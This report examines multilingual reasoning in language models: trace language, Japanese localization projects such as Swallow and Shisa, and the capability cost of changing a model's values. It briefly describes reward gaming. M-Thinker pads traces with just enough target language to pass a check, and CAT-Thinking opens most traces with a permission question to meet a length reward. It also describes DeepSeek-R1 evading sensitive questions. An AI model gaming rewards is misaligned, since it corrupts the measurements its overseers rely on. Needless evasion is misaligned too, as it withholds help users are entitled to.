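Reasoning in English often improves accuracy. On MGSM, the 14B version of s1 scored 83.2% in Japanese and 57.2% in Swahili, compared with 70.4% and 40.4% for the Qwen assistant it came from. s1 sometimes quoted a phrase from the question in the original language, then worked out its meaning in English.

Too much reasoning training in English and Chinese may make a model worse in less common languages. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to distill R1 into a Qwen model the same size as s1. The distilled model scored 22.4% in Telugu, compared with 58.0% for s1. Yong and colleagues suspect that it forgot some of its less common languages.

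*蒸留による日英推論型大規模言語モデル構築戦略の探索* (Mizuki, Okazaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a different problem. The Swallow researchers wanted a model that would reason about questions in both Japanese and English. They generated many of their training examples with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Because gpt-oss could not reason in Japanese, they kept all the reasoning traces in English, even for Japanese questions. They then trained a Japanese adaptation of Qwen3 8B on different combinations of examples. A trace counts as unfinished if the model never ends it, usually because the model repeats itself until it reaches the length limit.

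| Science, mathematics and code examples (500,000) | Japanese conversations (100,000) | Japanese mathematics | Unfinished traces, Japanese mathematics | English mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 75.8% | not applicable | 77.6% |
| English questions, gpt-oss traces | none | 85.9% | 1.5% | 88.2% |
| Japanese questions, gpt-oss traces | none | 86.2% | 1.3% | 85.8% |
| English questions, DeepSeek-R1 traces | none | 64.5% | 37.9% | 94.0% |
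| English questions, DeepSeek-R1 traces | with English traces | 81.2% | 3.6% | 93.8% |
| English questions, DeepSeek-R1 traces | without traces | 68.6% | 0% | 93.8% |

With gpt-oss traces, the model did as well at Japanese mathematics when the training questions were in English as when they were in Japanese. Training on R1's traces, which were about four times as long, gave better results in English mathematics but made the model unreliable in Japanese. Adding Japanese conversations with English traces fixed most of this problem. Adding the same conversations without traces also stopped the failures, but only because the model no longer reasoned at length about Japanese questions. A team that reuses its old Japanese chat data without adding traces could therefore lose this reasoning in Japanese while its English scores stay high.

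Qwen3 Swallow v0.1 had similar problems. The Swallow Project never released it because it failed to reason deeply when prompted in Japanese and sometimes left its reasoning trace unfinished. Both faults appear in the experiments above, so the choice of examples is a plausible cause, though the project doesn't name one. For v0.2, the team added examples with reasoning traces, for prompts in both languages, to the continued pretraining data. The model then wrote traces even before post-training. The later reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers to mathematics problems, so it did not encourage the model to write its traces in Japanese.

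### Forcing the trace through the prompt

*When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how well six open reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, could control the language of their reasoning traces. The tests covered English, Spanish, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Swahili, Bengali and Telugu. The researchers first told the model which language to think in. They then kept that instruction and also started the trace with a sentence in that language meaning "By request, I will start thinking in [language]." The table shows how adding this opening changed the results for the two largest models, averaged over the 11 languages.

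| Model | Test | Traces in the requested language | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation 32B | competition mathematics (AIME) | 46.3% to 97.9% | 25.5% to 17.0% |
| | graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.3% to 96.6% | 40.3% to 33.4% |
| | school arithmetic (MGSM) | 94.0% to 98.8% | 70.2% to 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | competition mathematics (AIME) | 32.9% to 95.8% | 44.8% to 29.6% |
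| | graduate-level science (GPQA) | 32.8% to 94.7% | 53.6% to 39.8% |
| | school arithmetic (MGSM) | 83.1% to 98.6% | 75.4% to 71.9% |

On the competition problems, both models lost about a third of their correct answers. Simply telling a model which language to think in had little effect in some languages. The DeepSeek distillation almost always thought in English when told to think in French. Told to think in Japanese on Japanese competition problems, it wrote about 80% of its traces in Chinese and 9% in Japanese.

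Yong and colleagues found a smaller drop in accuracy on school arithmetic, which is much easier. Given a translated opening and instructions in the target language, the 32B s1 model wrote 98.6% of its tokens in that language. Its accuracy fell from 91.2% to 90.5% in seven widely used languages, including English, and from 80.8% to 73.4% in Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. Reasoning in Swahili also took about 3.5 times as much computation as reasoning in French, probably because Swahili words split into more tokens.

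They also tried every combination of question language and trace language with the 14B model, to separate understanding a question from reasoning about it. With both in English, the model got 94.4% right. Changing only the trace to Swahili lowered this to 84.0%, while changing only the question lowered it to 59.6%. With both in Swahili, the model got 44.4%. On easy problems, most of the loss in accuracy came from understanding the question in Swahili. The trace language matters more on difficult problems. *Beyond Input Understanding* (2026) reports that accuracy falls much more steeply with difficulty when the trace is in a language with little training text.

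Weak traces may be only part of the problem, because the model may also make poorer use of a trace written in the local language. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) translated a model's Swahili and Telugu traces into English and gave them back to it. The model usually answered more accurately with the translations than with the originals, even though the reasoning was the same.

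### Training the model to reason locally

A small amount of training makes the model reason in the right language but does not restore its accuracy. Qi and colleagues trained the 7B DeepSeek distillation on 100 mathematics solutions translated into Japanese, Thai or Telugu. The model then reasoned in Thai or Telugu nearly every time and in Japanese about 80% of the time, but its accuracy fell on every test. Accuracy barely recovered when they used 250 examples.

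Reinforcement learning can directly reward a model for reasoning in the target language. DeepSeek's language-consistency reward for R1 is the share of words in the reasoning trace that belong to that language. A trace with 90 English words and 10 Chinese ones earns 0.9 if the target is English, and this is added to the reward for the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a slight fall in performance, which the developers accepted because people found the traces easier to read. The small loss is encouraging, but R1's base model was strongest in English and Chinese, so keeping those two apart should be easier than teaching it to reason in Thai.

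Whether a model reasons in the local language depends partly on what its reward checks. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) describes a medical model, CURE-Med, whose reward gives 65% of the weight to correctness, 30% to language and 5% to format. The language check covers only the final answer, so the model can reason in English without losing any reward. The reward for M-Thinker, another multilingual model, checks the language of both the trace and the answer. *Think Natively* (2025) reports that removing this language reward raised accuracy but led the model to answer every question in English. Even with the reward, *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) found that M-Thinker often filled its traces with Chinese and English, apparently adding just enough of the target language to pass the check.

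The largest comparison so far suggests that sustained training leaves a much smaller gap. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models with up to 8 billion weights on logic, arithmetic and similar tasks in 11 languages. They rewarded some versions for reasoning in English and others for reasoning in the language of the question. On languages used in training, the versions rewarded for reasoning in English scored an average of 1.3 to 4.1 points higher, depending on the model. The gap was much larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, Chinese, Japanese or German.

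These averages leave out the hardest cases. A reward can only reinforce something the model already does occasionally, so Dobler and colleagues tried local-language rewards only where at least 2.5% of the model's original reasoning traces were in that language. Alibaba's pretrained Qwen3 models met this condition, but most of its post-trained ones met it only for Chinese.

That may explain a result from Japan. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, tried to make the post-trained Qwen3 8B reason in Japanese by training it on some translated traces and then with a language reward. After 15,000 training steps, only 6 of 192 traces contained any Japanese. The same method made Qwen3 Swallow 8B reason in Japanese every time within a few hundred steps. Jinnai concludes that Swallow's continued pretraining on Japanese was necessary. But the obstacle may have been Alibaba's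 post-training, in which case the pretrained Qwen3 8B, which Jinnai did not test, might have learned to reason in Japanese without continued pretraining.

The resulting model, CAT-Thinking, was competitive with English-reasoning models on most English tests but weaker on Japanese science and mathematics. The comparison may understate how much capability was lost. Jinnai limited outputs to 4,096 tokens and had trained CAT-Thinking to stay within that limit, whereas the original Qwen3 tends to write much longer traces. On one biology question that both models answered correctly, Qwen3's trace was seven times as long as CAT-Thinking's. CAT-Thinking also began about 85% of its traces with a question about whether it was permitted to solve the problem, probably because this was an easy way to reach the minimum length for a reward during training.

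Other recent methods reduce the penalty further. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) trained separate models to reason in English and in each of several other languages, then copied some middle layers from the English model into the others. This closed most of the remaining gap without changing the language the models reasoned in. *LANG* (2026) gives the model hints during training and withdraws them at different times for different languages. It reports accuracy 24.1% higher than ordinary reinforcement learning on one mathematics test and 18.7% higher on another.

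The gap has therefore narrowed for languages with plenty of training text, mainly because researchers now train models to reason in those languages instead of using prompts to force them to. The gap remains substantial for Swahili, Telugu and Bengali. The early and recent studies used different models and tests, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### Does an English trace bring different values?

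If a model considers an Indonesian family's dilemma in English, it might draw on English-language ideas about independence before translating its conclusion. Studies of people give some reason to expect that the language of reasoning matters. *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language* (2024) reviews studies in which people made more practical choices when they considered moral dilemmas in a foreign language, apparently because they felt less emotionally involved. But that explanation depends on human emotion, so it is a weak guide to what a language model will do.

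Models use different moral language when they reason in different languages. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave Anthropic's models a scenario about launching nuclear weapons that didn't mention ethics or civilians. In one version, Opus used an average of 1.0 moral terms per response when reasoning in Japanese and 0.2 in English. The Japanese word *dōgi*, meaning moral duty, appeared in 37% of runs, and the English word "moral" in 3%. The researchers chose the list of terms after reading the reasoning traces, which may have exaggerated the contrast. The language of the question also changed, so the language of the reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference.

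*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found more overlap, with models drawing on the same broad moral concerns in every language. Their attention to care for others stayed fairly stable, but their attention to loyalty, authority and sanctity varied more, especially in the later steps of reasoning. Those three concerns are the most likely to matter in a dispute over family duty.

Tests that ask for correct answers offer little support for the idea that local traces improve cultural judgment. When Yong and colleagues made s1 reason in the language of the question, its scores on culture-specific questions showed small and inconsistent gains. CAT-Thinking, meanwhile, did worse than the Swallow model it came from on all three of Jinnai's cultural tests:

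| Test | CAT-Thinking, Japanese traces | Qwen3 Swallow 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday morality, written in Japan | 86.7% | 88.3% | 70.8% |
| Everyday morality, translated from English | 72.2% | 75.9% | 72.9% |
| Cultural bias (Jubaku) | 85.8% | 97.9% | 92.9% |

The model's scores fell on both Japanese and translated English morality questions. Jinnai suspects that training on mathematics and code had weakened its social judgment generally. Reasoning in an unfamiliar language can also make a model worse at moral questions, as it does with arithmetic. In *MET* (2026), forcing an untrained Qwen3 4B to reason in the user's language lowered its score on a moral-reasoning test by an average of 2.17 points. These losses of skill do not show whose values the models favour.

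A direct test would keep the question and answer in Indonesian and change only the trace, as Yong and colleagues did for arithmetic. The researcher could give the model the dilemma about the job in Rotterdam many times with English traces and many times with Indonesian ones, and count how often it advises the woman to put her career first. Translating each trace and giving it back to the model would show whether the advice depends on the language of the trace or on the reasoning the model tends to produce in that language.

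That distinction matters because developers often make local traces by translating foreign ones. Jinnai used gpt-oss to translate reasoning traces into Japanese, though only for mathematics and code. If a project translated traces of moral advice in the same way, its model could reason in fluent Japanese but still weigh a daughter's career against her father's care as the foreign model did.

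## Do stronger multilingual base models still need heavy localization?

Most of the projects described so far started from models that were weak in the local language. Newer base models are much better. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) tested several of them on MGSM, the school arithmetic problems used earlier. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by two generations of Alibaba's 32-billion-weight model.

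| Language | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 87.2 | 95.6 |
| Thai | 69.2 | 88.8 |
| Telugu | 58.0 | 84.0 |
| Swahili | 56.8 | 74.4 |
| Bengali | 82.4 | 83.2 |
| Japanese | 76.0 | 77.6 |

The Telugu score rose by 26 points without any localization. By comparison, training Llama 2 70B on 100 billion mostly Japanese tokens had raised its Japanese score by 13 points. If base models keep improving like this, a national project might need only light post-training. But these scores measure arithmetic, which is the same everywhere, so a model can do well in Thai while knowing little about Thailand.

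### What heavy training added to Qwen3 and gpt-oss

In February 2026 the Swallow Project released Japanese versions of two families of reasoning models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. It continued pretraining the Qwen3 models on about 200 billion tokens and the gpt-oss models on about 400 billion. OpenAI had released only post-trained versions of gpt-oss, so the team had to start from those. For Qwen3, the team aimed to surpass Alibaba's models in Japanese and match them in English.

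The next table compares each finished Swallow model with the foreign developer's own finished model of the same size. The gpt-oss results come from the Swallow Project's *GPT-OSS Swallow* (2026). Changes are in points, and "up" marks a gain reported without a figure. (In the 30B-A3B model, only about 3 billion of the 30 billion weights process each token.)

| | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 30B-A3B | Qwen3 32B | gpt-oss 20B | gpt-oss 120B |
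|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of Japan (JamC-QA) | +4.6 | +3.6 | +3.9 | +13.0 | +11.4 |
| Translation into Japanese | up | +7.3 | +2.6 | up | up |
| Science questions in Japanese (GPQA) | +3.8 | +3.8 | +3.6 | +4.2 | up |
| English tests | lower average | lower average | higher on many | mixed | mixed |
| Japanese average after training | 55.7 | 59.1 | 60.9 | 60.6 | 64.2 |
| English average after training | 69.4 | 73.2 | 79.2 | 78.8 | 80.4 |

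Only the 32B version of Qwen3 Swallow met the goal for English. It was also the only one of the three built on Alibaba's post-trained model, so the others' lower English scores don't prove forgetting.

The gpt-oss versions had larger gains and one large loss. On the AIME mathematics problems, the 20B model's score rose by 23.3 points and the 120B model's by 15.0, or 14 and 9 more of the 60 problems. Some of the gain may come from longer reasoning. The team ran OpenAI's models at their medium effort setting, while its own reinforcement learning on mathematics lengthened the Swallow models' reasoning traces, according to Okazaki. The 120B model's score on GPQA in English fell by 8.6 points. The team has not found the cause, but suspects its practice of always choosing the most probable next token, which it has since dropped for reasoning models.

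For the 8B Qwen3 model, the team also compared scores after each stage of training. Knowledge of Japan and translation improved during continued pretraining and then hardly changed. Training on example answers mainly helped with exam questions, science and mathematics, and reinforcement learning helped with the hardest science, mathematics and coding problems. The Swallow Project's view is that knowledge of Japan and translation skill come mainly from continued pretraining, and it also cites a study by Saito and colleagues in support. That study, *Why We Build Local Large Language Models* (2025), compared 35 existing Japanese and multilingual models. Those models differ in many ways besides their Japanese training text, so the before-and-after comparison of a single model is useful additional evidence.

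### More skills to lose

A stronger base model also has more skills that training can damage. Okazaki reports that ordinary continued pretraining turned Qwen3 and gpt-oss back into models that don't reason at length, and their scores fell sharply. The team prevented this by mixing in examples with reasoning traces, which made up 15% of the training text. When the team saved these examples for post-training instead, the model repeated itself without ever answering on 10 to 40% of AIME problems.

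The Swallow versions lack some of the original models' features, and nobody has checked whether they kept others. Users can turn reasoning off in Alibaba's Qwen3 but not in the Swallow version. According to the Swallow Project's *Qwen3 Swallow 32B RL v0.2* (2026), the developers also did not train it to use external tools, and they advise anyone who needs this to do their own post-training. For the gpt-oss versions, the Swallow Project's *GPT-OSS-Swallow-20B-RL-v0.1* (2026) recommends only the medium effort setting and says that the team did not test the models on long documents. The averages in the table do not reflect these limitations.

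*JOR-Bench* (Jinnai, 2026), an outside test, found a larger loss. It gave Qwen3 and Qwen3 Swallow 1,319 planning problems, such as deciding how many full-time and part-time workers a firm should schedule within its budget. The models had to solve each problem by writing a Python program that used OR-Tools, an optimization library. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in English for each of the five problem sets.

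| Problem set | Qwen3 8B | Swallow 8B | Qwen3 32B | Swallow 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndustryOR | 35.0 | 27.0 | 53.0 | 48.0 |
| MAMO | 38.9 | 12.3 | 50.2 | 28.6 |
| NL4OPT | 76.7 | 45.7 | 80.0 | 43.3 |
| OptiBench | 57.9 | 33.1 | 61.8 | 40.7 |
| OptMATH | 10.4 | 7.3 | 25.9 | 42.0 |

Swallow trailed the original model by an average of 18.7 points at 8B and 13.7 at 32B. When the problems were in Japanese, it trailed by 23.5 and 7.4 points, so Japanese training did not make it better than the original at solving these problems, even in Japanese. The exception was OptMATH, the hardest set, where the 32B Swallow model was well ahead in both languages.

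Much of the deficit may come from failures to supply readable code rather than from weaker mathematics. On MAMO, the 8B Swallow model failed to supply a readable block of code for 37.9% of the English problems, compared with 20.7% for Qwen3. That difference could account for about two-thirds of the gap between the two models. The ranking also depended on the software library. When Jinnai asked for programs using a different library, PuLP, the 32B Swallow model solved 31.5% of the same problems and Qwen3 solved 2.0%.

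Further training could also repair the weakness. CAT-Thinking, Jinnai's version of the 8B Swallow model, solved 85.2% of the MAMO problems after training that included mathematical formulation and code. A company that installed the Swallow model without this training would still get answers that often failed to follow the required format.

### Skipping continued pretraining

In *Shisa V2 405B*, Lin and Lensenmayer (2025) took a much lighter approach, adapting Meta's largest Llama 3.1 assistant (405 billion weights) using only post-training. Their core data was about 420 million tokens of example answers and 115 million tokens of preference data. That is roughly 370 times less text than Qwen3 Swallow's continued pretraining, or about 300 times less counting some Korean and Taiwanese Mandarin examples they added for this model.

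| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | Shisa V2 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese average | 72.4 | 80.5 |
| Conversation in Japanese, out of 10 | 7.95 | 9.08 |
| Japanese–English translation, out of 10 | 6.24 | 8.83 |
| Japanese language tasks (llm-jp-eval) | 67% | 67% |
| Following Japanese instructions | 45% | 45% |
| English average | 71.8 | 71.6 |
| Following English instructions | 88% | 82% |
| Coding | 79% | 83% |

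The Japanese average rose by 8 points and the English average barely moved, although scores for following English instructions fell by 6 points. The Japanese gains came mostly from conversation and translation, where another model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers. Scores on llm-jp-eval, a collection of more conventional language tasks, did not change. The model probably writes better Japanese than the original, but these results are weaker evidence that it knows more about Japan. Because the model is so large, training it on even this little text took about 69,000 hours of computing on NVIDIA's H100 chips.

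Ubitus, a company with government support to build a model for tourism, had originally proposed much heavier training, using 200 billion words of Chinese, Japanese and Korean to train Llama 3.1 405B. NEDO's *観光業向け多言語LLM開発・事業成果概要*, an official summary of the project, still calls the 405B model a continued-pretraining version. But the computing hours it lists for that model are for preference training and training on example answers, which fits Lin and Lensenmayer's account better.

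Lin and Lensenmayer explain the decision for the whole Shisa V2 family, not for the 405B model in particular. Newer base models had trained on more Japanese text, needed fewer tokens to represent it and wrote it better, so the developers no longer thought continued pretraining was worthwhile. They had also stopped adding Japanese tokens to the base model's vocabulary because, according to *Shisa V1 7B V2.1*, it took too much continued pretraining to recover the lost performance and stop the model from slipping into other languages. Fear of capability loss did lead the developers to choose a lighter method for handling tokens, but the decision did not involve values.

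The lighter method also left some of the models' defaults unchanged. Lin and Lensenmayer did no additional safety training, and they expect their models to inherit most of the base models' biases.

AI Singapore has not clearly made the same move. It trained its first SEA-LION models, with 3 and 7 billion weights, from scratch, then switched to continued pretraining of Llama and Gemma. AI Singapore's version list describes the Qwen3 version of SEA-LION v4 as trained on example answers, but its *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT* (2025) reports about 100 billion tokens of continued pretraining before training on 8 million question-and-answer pairs. That is half as much text as for v3, but still substantial. For v4.5, which uses Alibaba's newer Qwen3.6, Featherless' *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* (2026) mentions only extensive post-training. Version 4.8 went back to continued pretraining.

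### The price of local knowledge

Takase and Honda studied how much Japanese training improves a model relative to the computation it takes, which they measured as the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens. Most developers don't publish the languages in their training text, so they had each pretrained model write 100,000 passages without a prompt and counted how many were in Japanese. For Llama 2, whose language mix Meta did publish, this method ranked the languages in roughly the right order, with a correlation of about 0.8.

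Scores on arithmetic and exam questions in Japanese rose with the logarithm of the total training cost, whatever the language of the text. Knowledge of Japan depended on the cost of the Japanese training:

score = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(weights × Japanese tokens)

Every tenfold increase in Japanese training adds *b* points. If a base model has already trained on 100 billion Japanese tokens, another 100 billion doubles the total and adds 0.30*b*. If it has trained on a trillion, the same 100 billion adds only 0.04*b*, about a seventh as much. A project that starts from a stronger multilingual model therefore needs more local text to gain the same amount of knowledge. This may help explain why the gpt-oss models, which may have started with less Japanese, gained about three times as much knowledge of Japan as the Qwen3 models. The gpt-oss models also had twice as much further training.

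The table shows some of the models that Takase and Honda compared. The exam questions and arithmetic problems are translated from English, and the last two columns test knowledge of Japan. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Japanese training | Exam questions | Arithmetic | Encyclopedia questions | Quiz questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B assistant | none added | 28.7 | 53.2 | 30.7 | 27.5 |
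| Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B | continued pretraining | 36.2 | 60.0 | 58.3 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B assistant | none added | 61.2 | 76.0 | 26.8 | 49.9 |
| ABEJA Qwen2.5 32B | continued pretraining | 58.1 | 32.8 | 42.5 | 70.5 |
| Sarashina2.2 3B | from scratch | 30.2 | 60.4 | 52.0 | 68.2 |
| LLM-jp 3.1 13B | from scratch | 28.5 | 66.0 | 51.2 | 69.4 |

Sarashina, with only 3 billion weights, knew far more about Japan than Alibaba's 32B assistant but scored half as high on exam questions. ABEJA's model gained about 20 points on quiz questions but lost 43 in Japanese arithmetic. Its English arithmetic score rose slightly, so the drop may reflect trouble with the test's format or language. Takase and Honda still take the result as a warning to adapt strong models carefully.

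They conclude that continued pretraining has no cost advantage over training from scratch. That is fair for the added cost of learning about Japan, but it leaves out most of the cost of a complete model. A team that starts from scratch must also pay to train general skills, which a localization project gets free from Alibaba or Meta. For a ministry that wants a model that programs well and knows Japan in depth, adapting a foreign model is still much cheaper.

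The formula is also only a rough guide. It accounts for 57% of the variation in scores between models, so it could miss a moderate advantage for either method. It counts tokens but ignores their quality. In the Swallow team's earlier trials, Llama 3 learned considerably more about Japan from rewritten web pages than from the same number of tokens of ordinary web pages. The study covers only Japanese and models of up to 32 billion weights.

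### Training from scratch

Unlike AI Singapore, India's Sarvam AI replaced its adapted Mistral model with Sarvam-105B, which it trained from scratch. Training from scratch lets a developer design the token list for its own languages, which avoids the damage that adding tokens for Indian languages did to the Mistral model. The new model also has no earlier skills to lose and no foreign post-training in its weights, though training it on example answers from a foreign model could still bring in that model's defaults.

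The drawback of training from scratch is the cost of teaching the model general skills. A large country or a well-funded company may be able to afford this, but a small language also has too little text. Slovenia's estimated 40 billion tokens would be a tiny part of the trillions used to train a modern model. Its developers would have to make up the rest with text in English and other languages, and would pay to repeat much of the general training that a foreign base model has already had.

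### Where heavy training still pays

For a language that base models already handle well, post-training alone can produce a fluent assistant with little loss of English ability, as Shisa V2 shows for Japanese. Continued pretraining is worth considering if the model must know many facts about the country from memory, though it may be cheaper to let the model look them up, as Ubitus planned to do for its tourism service. It is also worth considering if the model needs to reason in the local language. Jinnai found that reasoning in Japanese required continued pretraining in Japanese.

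The case for heavy localization is stronger in languages where base models are very weak, such as Burmese, in which the larger SEA-LION v4.8 model improved greatly. If Takase and Honda's formula holds for other languages, even a few billion tokens can bring a large gain when the base model was trained on very few in that language. But these languages also have the least text available, as the Sailor2 team found with Lao.

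## Does changing a model's values cost as much as changing its language?

The claim that fear of capability loss keeps developers from changing a model's values rests partly on the assumption that a deep change of values takes a lot of training, as learning a language does. It may take much less, because a model can usually already describe both sides of a moral question.

### Why people confuse the two costs

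Capability loss from changing a model's language or its values follows further training and appears as lower scores on the same benchmarks. Suppose a ministry trains a model on 100 billion tokens of Thai and then on 5,000 examples of family advice, and its coding score drops by four points. The score doesn't show which step caused the drop. Many projects also change language and values at the same time. Sarvam AI replaced politically slanted answers during the same training that taught Sarvam-M Indian languages, and it never trained a version without the replacements.

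Changing a model's values takes far less data than changing its language. Perplexity, an American search company, removed Chinese political censorship from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with about 40,000 prompts, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. Even at 2,000 tokens per example, that is 80 million tokens, less than a thousandth of what the first Swallow models were trained on. Shisa V2's core post-training data, at about 535 million tokens, was also far smaller than Swallow's training data.

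Nobody seems to have measured how far language training and value training each move the weights of the same model. In the experiments with frozen weights, models learned Igbo less well once more than 37.5% of the model was frozen, so a new language apparently needs much of the network. Some value changes need far less. *An Empirical Survey of Model Merging Algorithms for Social Bias Mitigation* (Shirafuji, Saito and Kimura, 2025) cites work by Lutz and colleagues that traced gender stereotypes to fewer than 0.5% of a model's weights. Editing only those weights maintained or improved accuracy on other tasks. The comparison is loose, though, because a stereotype is much narrower than a moral outlook.

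| | Teaching a language | Changing values |
|---|---|---|
| Typical data | billions to hundreds of billions of tokens | thousands to tens of thousands of examples |
| What the model has to learn | words, grammar, facts | which of several answers to prefer |
| Weights involved | much of the network | possibly a small part, at least for stereotypes and refusals |
| Skills most at risk | English knowledge, coding, following instructions | judgments close to the trained topic, and reasoning if the examples leave it out |
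| Main remedy | replay, better code and mathematics text, frozen weights | varied examples, including cases where the old answer was right |

### An experiment with four models

A researcher could separate the costs by training four models from the same base: one with neither kind of training, one with each kind alone, and one with both. Here are some invented coding scores:

| | No value training | Value training |
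|---|---|---|
| No language training | 80 | 79 |
| Language training | 74 | 71 |

Language training alone costs 6 points and value training alone costs 1. But value training costs 3 points in a model that has already had language training. The extra 2 points are an interaction, a cost that appears only when a project does both. In symbols, with S for a model's score, the interaction is

(S_language − S_both) − (S_neither − S_values)

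The models without value training would need to be trained on the same number of examples in the same format, with answers that express the base model's own views. Otherwise the researcher would mistake the effects of any extra post-training for effects of the change in values. The researcher would also have to check that value training changed the models' views equally with and without language training, since a smaller change might well reduce capability less.

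The interaction would be hard to detect because it combines the sampling errors of four scores. If each score has a standard error of 1.4 points, as on the arithmetic test GSM8K, the interaction's standard error is 2.8 points. The researcher could not distinguish the 2 points in the example from noise without comparing the models question by question or using more questions.

No published study appears to have trained all four models. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues came closest in *Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?* (2025). They tested Llama models and the Swallow models built from them, with and without prompts meant to reduce social bias. But prompts don't change a model's weights, and they trained only one model to be less biased, the 70B Swallow assistant. Giving Meta's 70B assistant the same training would have supplied the fourth model, although the two assistants also differ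 in their earlier post-training.

### Namazu

Without such an experiment, the best evidence comes from companies that changed a model's leanings and then retested its skills. The Tokyo company Sakana AI released the first versions of its Namazu model in March 2026, and they performed similarly to their base models in mathematics, knowledge and coding. A later version, dated to August by OpenRouter's *Sakana Namazu* (2026), uses Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

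Sakana AI tuned this version to refuse less often on certain topics and to give less slanted answers. It compared the result with Kimi K2.6 on six tests:

| Test | What it measures | Who built it | Namazu compared with Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME26 | competition mathematics | outside organization | high performance kept |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning | outside researchers | high performance kept |
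| LiveCodeBench v6 | coding | outside researchers | high performance kept |
| JFBench | following Japanese instructions | Preferred Networks, a Japanese company | higher |
| Translation | Japanese names and polite forms | Sakana AI | higher |
| FairPoliticsQA | answers that don't favour one country's values | Sakana AI | 34.1% to 56.3% |

If the neutrality score is the share of answers that count as neutral, the share of slanted answers fell from 65.9% to 43.7%, so about two-thirds of the slant remained. The company that trained the model also wrote this test and may have trained the model on similar questions. An independent test on different topics would be stronger evidence.

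The mathematics, knowledge and coding tests are easier to trust because outsiders built them, but they could miss a small loss of capability. AIME26 has only 30 problems, so one more wrong answer lowers the score by 3.3 points. None of the six tests covers long documents or languages other than Japanese and English.

Namazu's training also changed more than the model's values. Sakana AI's *Sakana Namazu* describes extra training for both neutrality and better Japanese. According to Sakana AI, Takuya Akiba, who represents its language model team, says the training also covered Japanese culture and made the model's style and reasoning more familiar to people in Japan. The combined training apparently caused little capability loss, which suggests that the value training caused little too, but gains from one part could have hidden losses from the other.

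Neutrality and a Japanese outlook are also different goals. A model could describe a territorial dispute even-handedly and still tell a woman in Osaka that she owes her parents nothing. FairPoliticsQA concerns political neutrality, and Sakana AI's published comparison includes no test of the advice a model gives on matters such as family duty.

### R1 1776

Perplexity trained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions the model had avoided, which is closer to a pure value change. It released the new model as R1 1776 in early 2025. Human experts identified about 300 sensitive topics, and the company then trained the model on selected questions and answers, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*.

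To test the change, Perplexity built a set of more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and language models judged how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitized answer. Perplexity's *R1 1776* reports that the model performed on par with the original in mathematics and reasoning, based on four public tests of exam knowledge, reading and mathematics (MMLU, DROP, MATH-500 and AIME 2024). Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* notes small differences between the two models' scores. None of the tests covers coding, but training on answers about Chinese politics probably didn't damage coding much more than mathematics.

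Removing a refusal can even make a model more useful. Neowin gives the example of an investor who asks what would happen to Nvidia's share price if China invaded Taiwan. A model that won't discuss an invasion can't help with the financial question.

Perplexity's test measures whether the model answers, not whose account it gives. Perplexity has not disclosed where the training answers came from. If another foreign model wrote them, R1 1776 may now give that model's view of China where it used to avoid answering, and a judge looking for evasions could miss this.

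### The alignment tax

Other attempts to change a model's behaviour have caused larger losses of capability. OpenAI measured such a loss, known as an alignment tax, when it turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that after reinforcement learning based on people's preferences, the model did worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension, common-sense questions and translation from French.

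OpenAI greatly reduced the losses by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, a form of replay, and people liked the answers no less. The model still trailed GPT-3 in reading comprehension and translation. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour worked less well. Even with replay, post-training the largest version took under 2% of the computation used to pretrain it.

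InstructGPT's capability loss overstates the loss from changing values alone, because its training also taught a text predictor to follow instructions. Safety training for reasoning models starts from finished assistants and changes less. *STAR-1* (2025) describes training these models on 1,000 safety examples, each including reasoning about a written policy. Average safety scores improved by 40%, and reasoning scores fell by only 1.1%.

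The form of the training examples can affect a model's capabilities more than the values they teach. *Safety Tax* (2025) compares safety examples that contain full reasoning with refusals that follow a very short reasoning trace. The short refusals made the model safer but reduced its reasoning ability much more. The Swallow researchers saw something similar when they trained their model on Japanese conversations without reasoning traces. It stopped reasoning at length in Japanese, even though the conversations had nothing to do with safety. A ministry that trained a reasoning model on short, direct answers about family duty could cause the same loss and wrongly blame it on the new values.

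### Less bias and less common sense

Value training may also damage a model's judgment on closely related subjects that general benchmarks don't test. Yamamoto and colleagues tested for this in Japanese with SOBACO, a set of 11,952 questions about age, gender and rank. They made the questions from 132 templates, which they wrote by hand, by varying the names, wording and order of the answers.

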